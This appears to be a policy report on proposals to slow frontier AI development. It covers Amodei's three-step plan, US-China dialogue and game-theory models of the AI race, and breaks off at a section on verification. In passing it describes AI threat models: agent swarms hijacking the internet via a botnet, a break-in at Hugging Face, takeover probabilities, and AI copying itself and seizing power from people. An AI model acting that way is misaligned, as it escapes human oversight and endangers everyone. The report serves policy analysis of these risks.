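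The signatories were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They thought society might need more time for safety work, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately.

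The signatories asked for the option to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. That probably helped attract signatures, since people who disagreed about when or whether to slow down could still agree that the option should exist. Signing also did not commit the executives to anything.

### Amodei's three steps

By September some of the signatories wanted to actually slow AI development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown.

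Two things had convinced him. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in is well documented, but the forecast is his own judgement and he gave no calculation for it.

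Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want companies to stop training models. They should take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders should confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

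1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, for example from METR, the same continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
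3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, add that the industry hasn't decided what it would slow. It could limit the abilities of new models, the total compute, or the share of compute used to develop new models instead of serving customers. The choice matters because a company could obey a limit on compute while its AI researchers found ways to do more with the same amount.

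The third step consists of four possible agreements with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause, according to Aditya Sinha's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. The third agreement would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles in the 1970s. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one answering routine questions.

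Other AI leaders responded warmly but briefly. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not address either of Amodei's worries, because self-improvement happens inside the companies before any release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

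In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators at every frontier company, and would set speed limits on self-improvement. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so it is hard to see why he included a full pause on his ladder for China.

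### Slowing down without losing the lead

The most disputed part of the September essay concerns China. Amodei argued that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). To protect that lead, he wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, crack down on distillation, and better guard AI companies' secrets.

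These demands arise because Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, which is longer than the current American lead. Epoch AI's latest estimate of that lead is six to seven months, so American companies acting alone could slow down by only about half a year. Anthropic has separately argued that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just long enough for the slowdown. But if American companies used all of that lead for safety work, they would have none left when the work was finished.

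The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn partly by distilling American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to learn from. The essay mtslive, in *America First*, raises the possibility that the United States could therefore control the pace of AI by itself, without a deal. Nobody knows how much of China's progress in catching up comes from distillation, so acting alone would be a gamble.

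Amodei thinks the American lead is good for safety too. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, nothing would prevent them from pushing ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Beijing might see a large American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning that China could move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

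Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because Amodei's first worry about a Chinese lead is that Chinese developers would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz criticizes that passage more convincingly, arguing that the American companies have plainly not been preventing those risks.

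### A dialogue limited to shared dangers

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes a more modest arrangement that would not slow AI development. His Strategic AI Dialogue would cover only dangers that threaten both countries and that neither can fully prevent alone. Each country would keep its export controls and continue to compete. Bishop wrote the proposal with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because he thinks AI "should have a say". He doubts that the dialogue is politically feasible.

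Scott Bessent and He Lifeng would lead the dialogue, as they did when the official talks began in September. But Bishop wants much more structure than the two governments have announced. The delegations would meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and each leader would attend at least twice. Officials would negotiate between meetings, while scientists would work on particular risks. Companies could advise the delegations but could not take part in the negotiations. Bishop also wants the armed forces and intelligence services to take part, since civilian regulators could do little about some of the worst dangers.

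Nuclear command comes first on his agenda, which also covers AI accidents, cyberattacks, financial stability and catastrophic biology. The biological risks include mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. He also includes unemployment, which is a strange choice for a dialogue about shared vulnerabilities because each country can deal with its own labour market, and a long agenda lets officials discuss easy subjects to avoid hard ones.

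Others would start with smaller steps. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that a slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity, keeping AI from terrorists and holding low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment prefers "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. This approach requires no trust, but it gives neither country a reason to go slower than it otherwise would.

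Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, proposes replacing the crisis hotline with an early-warning system. A few governments own all the nuclear weapons, but AI models spread among millions of users, so a call between two capitals may come too late.

| | July letter | Amodei's plan | Bishop's dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Nearly 1,400 employees, but no government | Anthropic, with OpenAI matching the first step | Nobody |
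| What did they promise? | Nothing; they asked Washington to help develop tools | To admit embedded evaluators | Nothing |
| What could anyone check? | Whether Washington backed an international effort | Whether evaluators arrived, but not everything they found | Whether the two sides met every quarter |
| What did they do afterwards? | Several signatories called for a slowdown | Anthropic began working with evaluators | Washington and Beijing set up a looser dialogue |

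### The case for cooperating

Supporters of a deal argue that neither country can protect itself alone, because downloaded models and runaway agents cross borders. This argument is currently stronger for China than for the United States. Most frontier models are American, so Washington could considerably reduce the danger of a runaway system by regulating its own companies, though that will change if Chinese companies catch up.

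A side that holds back alone also gives the other an advantage. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore says the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer if they held back, but each speeds up for fear that the other will. Companies face the same problem, which is why the July signatories went to Washington instead of slowing down on their own. The dilemma is a reason to act together, but it does not prove that both governments want the same outcome.

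Rivals could share some safety work even without a slowdown. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, considers whether cooperating on different kinds of safety work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification research and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely) are suitable areas for cooperation.

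A procedure for reporting accidents describes what people should do, so a rival would learn little from it about how to build a better model. Verification tools work only if both sides trust them, so each has a reason to let the other inspect the design. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, because they can reveal dangerous knowledge.

However, safety research can turn out to make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, many of them concerned with safety, showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. The method later helped to turn erratic language models into ChatGPT. A government that had shared it as harmless safety research would have helped its rival build a valuable product.

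Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviets about the idea of permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. Better locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer. But when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that sharing the engineering would reveal too much about how American warheads worked.

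### The case against, and the replies

American politicians mostly object that China would win the AI race. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that if Congress rushed rules into law the United States "will lose the race to China", which he called "a threat to every single American". Trump dismissed the alarm about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, doubts Beijing's motives. He thinks it is driven mainly by the risk of "falling further behind".

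The fear of cheating is reasonable, but how much damage cheating could do depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose American companies lead by six months and both countries agree to pause development. If China secretly resumes work and inspectors find out after three months, the Americans can resume too, still about three months ahead. If inspectors take a year to find out, the Americans will have lost their lead. A deal therefore needs a way to detect cheating before the rival can catch up, and Singer concedes that the science of verification is young.

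Senator Ted Cruz made the point about winning by saying that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". This preference makes sense for weapons that obey their owners, but systems that nobody controls would be as dangerous to Americans whichever country had built them.

Another objection is that China would demand chips in return for safety commitments. This has some basis, since Bessent and He negotiate over trade and AI together. The exchange would also favor China, which could withdraw its commitments at any time after buying chips that the United States could not take back. Amodei would keep the two subjects separate by "holding the line on export controls" while talking about safety. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also supports three bills that would limit what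 the negotiators could offer. They are the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales; and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to reveal their location.

But Beijing is unlikely to agree to a deal that offers it nothing it wants. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a pact that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to hold back Chinese AI unless Beijing also agrees to slow down. The threat can work only if the United States is willing to relax the pressure once China complies, so chips would be part of the bargain after all. Washington could reduce the risk by letting China rent chips located outside its borders instead of buying them, because the United States could then cut off access.

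A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how an eighteen-month pause would delay cures for cancer.

The disagreement is about whether a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to justify postponing AI's benefits. As a rough calculation, cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if more advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would mean ten million more deaths. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill eight billion people, 800 times as many. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800, or an eighth of a percentage point. The delay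 would probably lead to fewer than ten million deaths, because new drugs need years of trials and people could keep using existing models. But nobody can measure how much it would reduce the risk. Sinha points out that imagining a large enough disaster can justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause supply the estimate.

Critics on the left and right suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that keep others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares when the essay appeared. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually capture their regulators. J. D. Vance had made a similar complaint in Paris. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI called Trump in August to stop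 a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three companies.

Whether this happens depends on the rule, since a cap on the most advanced models would hold the leaders back. Sinha also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which would be surprising if the government were captured.

The suspicion about the evaluators is better founded. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the state employs bank supervisors, while Anthropic chooses and contracts its own evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has complained that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Having a public body choose the evaluators would answer that complaint. Sacks also thinks that the leading companies can slow down whenever they like, and that the fear of lawsuits already makes them careful. But lawsuits come after the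 damage, and a company that caused a large enough disaster could never pay for it.

### What Beijing fears

China's government rejected Amodei's plan within days. The foreign ministry said that "narratives of threat" would "serve only to disrupt the process of global AI governance". Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reported that Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing Chinese AI and preserving American dominance. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University blamed commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinGape. These critics are interested parties, but the essay gave them some evidence, because Amodei asked China to slow down while also asking Washington to widen its lead.

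Xi describes the danger in terms familiar to American safety researchers. In the summer of 2026, he warned of a "loss of control" and said that countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control". But he has never concluded that development should slow down. His wording allows for building AI as fast as possible, provided that people stay in charge of it.

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that the two countries' fears differ more than this shared vocabulary suggests. American AI leaders worry that recursive self-improvement will soon run out of control. Chinese companies have less compute and are making slower progress, so they think that moment is far away and see little reason to slow down. The Chinese government worries more about chatbots that say the wrong thing about Tiananmen Square, create emotional dependence or help to start a mass movement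 against the Communist Party. Chan thinks the two countries' fears have recently converged somewhat. China's security chief warned about AI-led cyberattacks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and a senior internet regulator cited the American break-outs when he warned of "extreme loss of control".

Chinese policy documents support Chan's account of what the state enforces. The rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require its output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard directs developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, mostly about forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content.

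But official concern about runaway AI is older than Chan's examples suggest. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize power from people. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its main principles. Neither version is binding or limits how capable a model may become.

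The two governments therefore disagree more about how soon AI could escape control than about whether it could. Some Chinese scientists are as worried as Amodei. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". Singer thinks Beijing may change its position once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he and Chan are both right, export controls have a drawback, because slowing those models also delays the evidence that might persuade China to negotiate.

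## Whether restraint is rational for two rivals

Opponents of a joint slowdown tend to assume that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does, while supporters tend to assume that each would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which beliefs about AI lead to each conclusion, but not which beliefs are correct.

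### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker soon added the story about prisoners. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026) retells it to explain why AI companies don't slow down. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both keep quiet, each gets a short sentence. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets the longest sentence. If both confess, both get a medium one. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Promising each other silence wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

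The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described it in 1755. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post. A hare runs past, and any of them could leave his post to catch it alone. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who expects the others to stay has no reason to leave. If he expects someone to leave, he should take the hare.

Rivals in a stag hunt need reassurance that the other will cooperate, since neither wants to cheat a cooperating partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, each wants to cheat even if the other cooperates, so a deal has to include penalties or rewards.

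### A worked example

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards the most advanced AI or to restrain themselves. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains. A catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by D. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.10 if one state races, 0.15 if both do, and zero if neither does.

Each state's expected payoff is its gain or loss from the race, minus the chance of catastrophe times D:

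- If neither races, each gets 0.
- If one races, it gets 10 − 0.10D, and the other gets −10 − 0.10D.
- If both race, each gets −0.15D.

D is in the same units as the gain, so D = 50 means a catastrophe would be five times as bad as losing the race. A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

With D = 50, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
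| A races | 5, −15 | −7.5, −7.5 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 7.5 by racing and 15 by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

With D = 150, they are in a stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| A races | −5, −25 | −22.5, −22.5 |

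Now A prefers to show restraint if B does, because it would lose 5 by racing alone. But if B races, A still loses slightly less by racing too.

With D = 300, restraint is best whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a harmony game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −40, −20 |
| A races | −20, −40 | −45, −45 |

The changes happen at D = 100 and D = 200. When the rival restrains, racing gains 10 and adds 0.10 to the chance of catastrophe, so it is the better choice only if D is below 100. When the rival is already racing, racing too avoids a loss of 10 and adds only 0.05, so it is the better choice until D reaches 200.

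These numbers are invented. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, contains a similar table with a warning to focus on the order of the outcomes, not the exact figures.

A state in the stag hunt doesn't need to be certain that its rival will show restraint. In this example, it should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 200/D − 1. The two sides need less trust in each other when both fear a catastrophe more. The chance required is about 82 per cent at D = 110, 33 per cent at D = 150 and 5 per cent at D = 190.

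The stag hunt arises because the danger is shared. Some early models of the AI race left this out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, the risk from ignoring safety falls only on the developer that ignores it. If each state in the example suffered only from its own accidents, at a chance of 0.10, racing would be the better choice below D = 100 and never above it, whatever the rival did. A common danger unites the rivals in the films, but here it makes restraining alone less worthwhile, because a state that does so is still exposed to its rival's accidents.

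### Why the dispute turns on estimates of risk

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about the numbers in the tables. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's testing centre until 2026, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast as they could (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.50 if both states race and 1/3 if only one does. The thresholds then fall from 100 to 30 and from 200 to 60. At D = 50 the game becomes a stag hunt, and at D = 150 restraint is best whatever the other state does.

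Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of doom, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It acknowledges that people could do terrible damage with such tools. It is sceptical of numerical estimates of catastrophe and offers none, but a sceptic who put the risks at a tenth of those in the example would raise the thresholds to 1,000 and 2,000. Even D = 300 would then be a prisoner's dilemma. Christiano and the sceptic could therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still recommend opposite policies.

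The value of winning matters just as much. If leading in AI were worth 2 instead of 10, the thresholds would be 20 and 40, and restraint would be best even at D = 50. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would lose less by slowing down alone than most people assume, because China would slow down too. It estimates that without American work to follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. The argument is plausible, but the article concedes that limits on American compute would still use up much of the lead.

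Washington may also overestimate what it stands to lose. Qian asked people there how large a lead would let the United States slow down comfortably, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing to China shapes their views more than the measured gap does.

The comparison with an alien invasion assumes the harmony game, since each country in the films would fight whatever the other did. If Washington and Beijing saw AI that way, neither would be racing now. Their racing fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt without trust. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that in September David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, rejected a slowdown because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". That would be a good reason to race in either game. Only an offer of a slowdown that both sides could verify would show which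 game they are in, because a government in a stag hunt would accept and keep to it, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would look for a way to cheat.

The two governments may also estimate D differently. If A puts it at 150 and B puts it at 50, B races whatever A does, and A races too once it realises this. Such a gap could arise if Chinese leaders think loss of control is much further off than American developers do.

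### Models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

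Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger rises with the number of teams and how hostile they are to each other, and falls if skill matters more than cutting corners. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

Two rival teams can be in more danger when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose each has a random capability between 0 and 1, and an enmity of 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, because a higher level would make it lose too often and a lower one would make winning too dangerous. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2, because at any higher level its rival could take fewer precautions and overtake it. The average lead between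 two such teams is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent.

Most of the extra danger comes from close races. A team that knew it was 0.8 ahead would set its safety level at 0.8. So news that China was far behind might make Washington more careful, while news that the gap had closed would make it less careful. The finding is about knowing a rival's progress, not about knowing whether it is keeping an agreement. Inspectors would therefore avoid much of the problem if they could confirm that a limit had held without revealing how advanced the models were.

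Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a simpler choice, in which two states either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary the gap in ability, the value of winning, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They chose 15 per cent after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, which they concede are very uncertain.

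The model has four possible outcomes, depending on these values. Both states race when they are nearly level and the harm from losing control seems small. When the harm is great enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, they may face a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The leader pauses then because it would probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. American critics of a slowdown fear this last outcome, though the model produces it only if the laggard is not very worried about losing control.

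Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller prize and greater uncertainty about superintelligence make a pause more stable. They think both governments' fear of losing control is growing, but admit there is little room for a moratorium so far. Their evidence is largely open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what Trump or Xi Jinping believes. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

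### The argument that racing defeats itself

Other researchers try to show that states are in a stag hunt already. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two beliefs that supporters of a race usually hold. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments know this and care above all about their survival. They don't defend either belief. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons:

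1. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. It could use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed limited.
2. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. An advantage would be decisive only if abilities grew very fast, which is also when control is hardest, and a race leaves less time to work on it.
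3. The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They therefore argue that a deal can work even if verification is far from perfect. But in the worked example the chance had to be about 82 per cent at D = 110, so their optimism depends on how much worse they think racing is.

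Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that ought to race. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build the system. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

Supporters of a race can consistently dispute parts of this argument. Losing control of a superintelligence that could defeat any army would certainly be terrible, but its power doesn't make that likely. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the probability, and the worked example suggests that the conclusion depends heavily on it. Their third danger would also matter less to a ruler who expected to be the one in control. Xi, for example, might see a system that secured the Communist Party's rule as a benefit.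 The argument doesn't apply to people who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, because they reject its first assumption, but they also have less reason to race.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, contrary to the view that each gains by racing. Their conclusion would follow immediately in a harmony game. In a stag hunt, it holds only when each side has good reason to expect the other to show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it is false, although mutual restraint would leave both states better off.

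Martin and Kelly address that condition in their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later. They argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can examine. If they are right, Sacks's objection is much weaker in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, detected violations would also have to be penalized.

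### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a penalty with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals could first spy on the project and secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on its data centres or bomb them.

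Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid. They expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a single American project modeled on the Manhattan Project. They oppose this too, because satellites would easily spot such a project and rivals could attack it.

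During the Cold War, some Americans said that they would rather be "dead than Red". Hendrycks and his colleagues fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control of AI. In the worked example, this attitude corresponds to a D below 10, at which states always race. They contrast it with the attitude of Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

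The threat of sabotage reduces what a state can expect to gain by racing alone. At D = 50, a state that races alone expects to gain 5. If its project costs 2 and its rival has a better than 60 per cent chance of disabling it in time, the state should expect a net loss from racing, so the threat can deter even if sabotage might fail. Salib's proposal to throttle Chinese AI until Beijing agrees to a deal also relies on reducing a racer's expected gain, but by economic means.

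Critics doubt that a rival could tell when to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued in April 2025 that the plan would need clearer lines that states must not cross. The obvious line is the point at which AI systems begin to develop their successors without people, but companies are approaching it gradually, and the last steps might happen too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. A limit on compute would be easier to recognise, although it would cover some harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that need less compute.

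States would also try to protect themselves. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. A government that feared sabotage could similarly bury its data centres, spread them out or copy a model's weights to several places. Its rivals would then find quiet sabotage harder and have more reason to consider missiles. Secrecy would also make it harder to check whether states were keeping an agreement.

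The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Katzke and Futerman expect the same attacks as Hendrycks and his colleagues, but see them as a reason not to race. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so covert sabotage might go unnoticed and deter nobody. A state might also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

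Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that the threat exists whether or not anyone approves of it. A government that expects to lose its independence will think about attacking, so both sides are safer if each knows in advance what the other would do. They point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

But Washington did not attack China's nuclear program, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments may be just as reluctant to attack an AI project in a country that now has nuclear weapons. The threat is also unbalanced now, because most frontier projects are American. If Washington accepted MAIM, it would be telling OpenAI and Anthropic that China might sabotage their most ambitious work and that it saw this as part of a stable arrangement.

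### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as one player, but several companies compete within each country and also fear slowing down alone, as The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* notes. Suppose that nine developers each add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from 18 per cent to 16, but that developer may lose all its customers. A government could require its companies to stop together, but it would have to treat them all equally and know what each was doing.

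Domestic politics also changes what leaders want. A president gets credit for an American lead while he is in office, but a catastrophe might come years after he leaves. His own D could therefore be much smaller than his country's. Legislators can block the concessions a deal requires, and executives whose companies would lose money can lobby against it. In China, Xi has to consider economic growth and the party's control, though he need not worry about the next election.

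The models also assume that everyone knows the odds. But nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous, and in laboratory experiments on shared disasters, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much restraint would be enough. Roussel and colleagues found that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages a pause. Uncertainty about where the danger begins could have the opposite effect, since each government could tell itself that the next system was still safe.

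Most of the simple models also have the states choose only once, while real governments deal with each other for years. Repeated dealings can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. The table for D = 50 can be read as one year's dealings. If each state restrains itself until it catches the other racing, then races every year afterwards, a state that cheats gains 5 in the first year and loses 7.5 in every later one. Restraint is then the better choice if, each year, the chance that the dealings continue for another year is above 40 per cent. If it takes two years to detect cheating, the chance has to be above 63 per cent.

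RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, analyses a fuller version of such a game. In each period, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until one reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work. Sytsma and Moon find that fear of catastrophe alone deters some cheating, since the cheating state would suffer too. Deterring a state from cheating to reach AGI first is harder, and requires that its rival be able to detect the cheating. As AGI seems to get closer, there is less time left to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment weakens just when the temptation is greatest. They therefore recommend devising penalties that would still matter after AGI is reached. For example, a state that cheated might lose its share of AGI's benefits.

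Sytsma and Moon also add a stage before the race, in which each government decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. A government that does not know what its companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Whether restraint is possible depends on the less willing government, so they suggest that one side might help pay for the other's oversight. They advise governments to treat compute registries, licences, data centre audits and incident reports as part of their security, not only as regulation, because a deal would depend on the evidence these provide.

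## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other throughout the Cold War, yet they limited their nuclear weapons in ways that each could check. Most plans for policing an AI agreement draw on that experience, but involve counting chips instead of missiles. The number of chips someone has is a good guide to whether they can train a large model, but a much poorer guide to what people do with a model that already exists.

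### What arms control agreements could check

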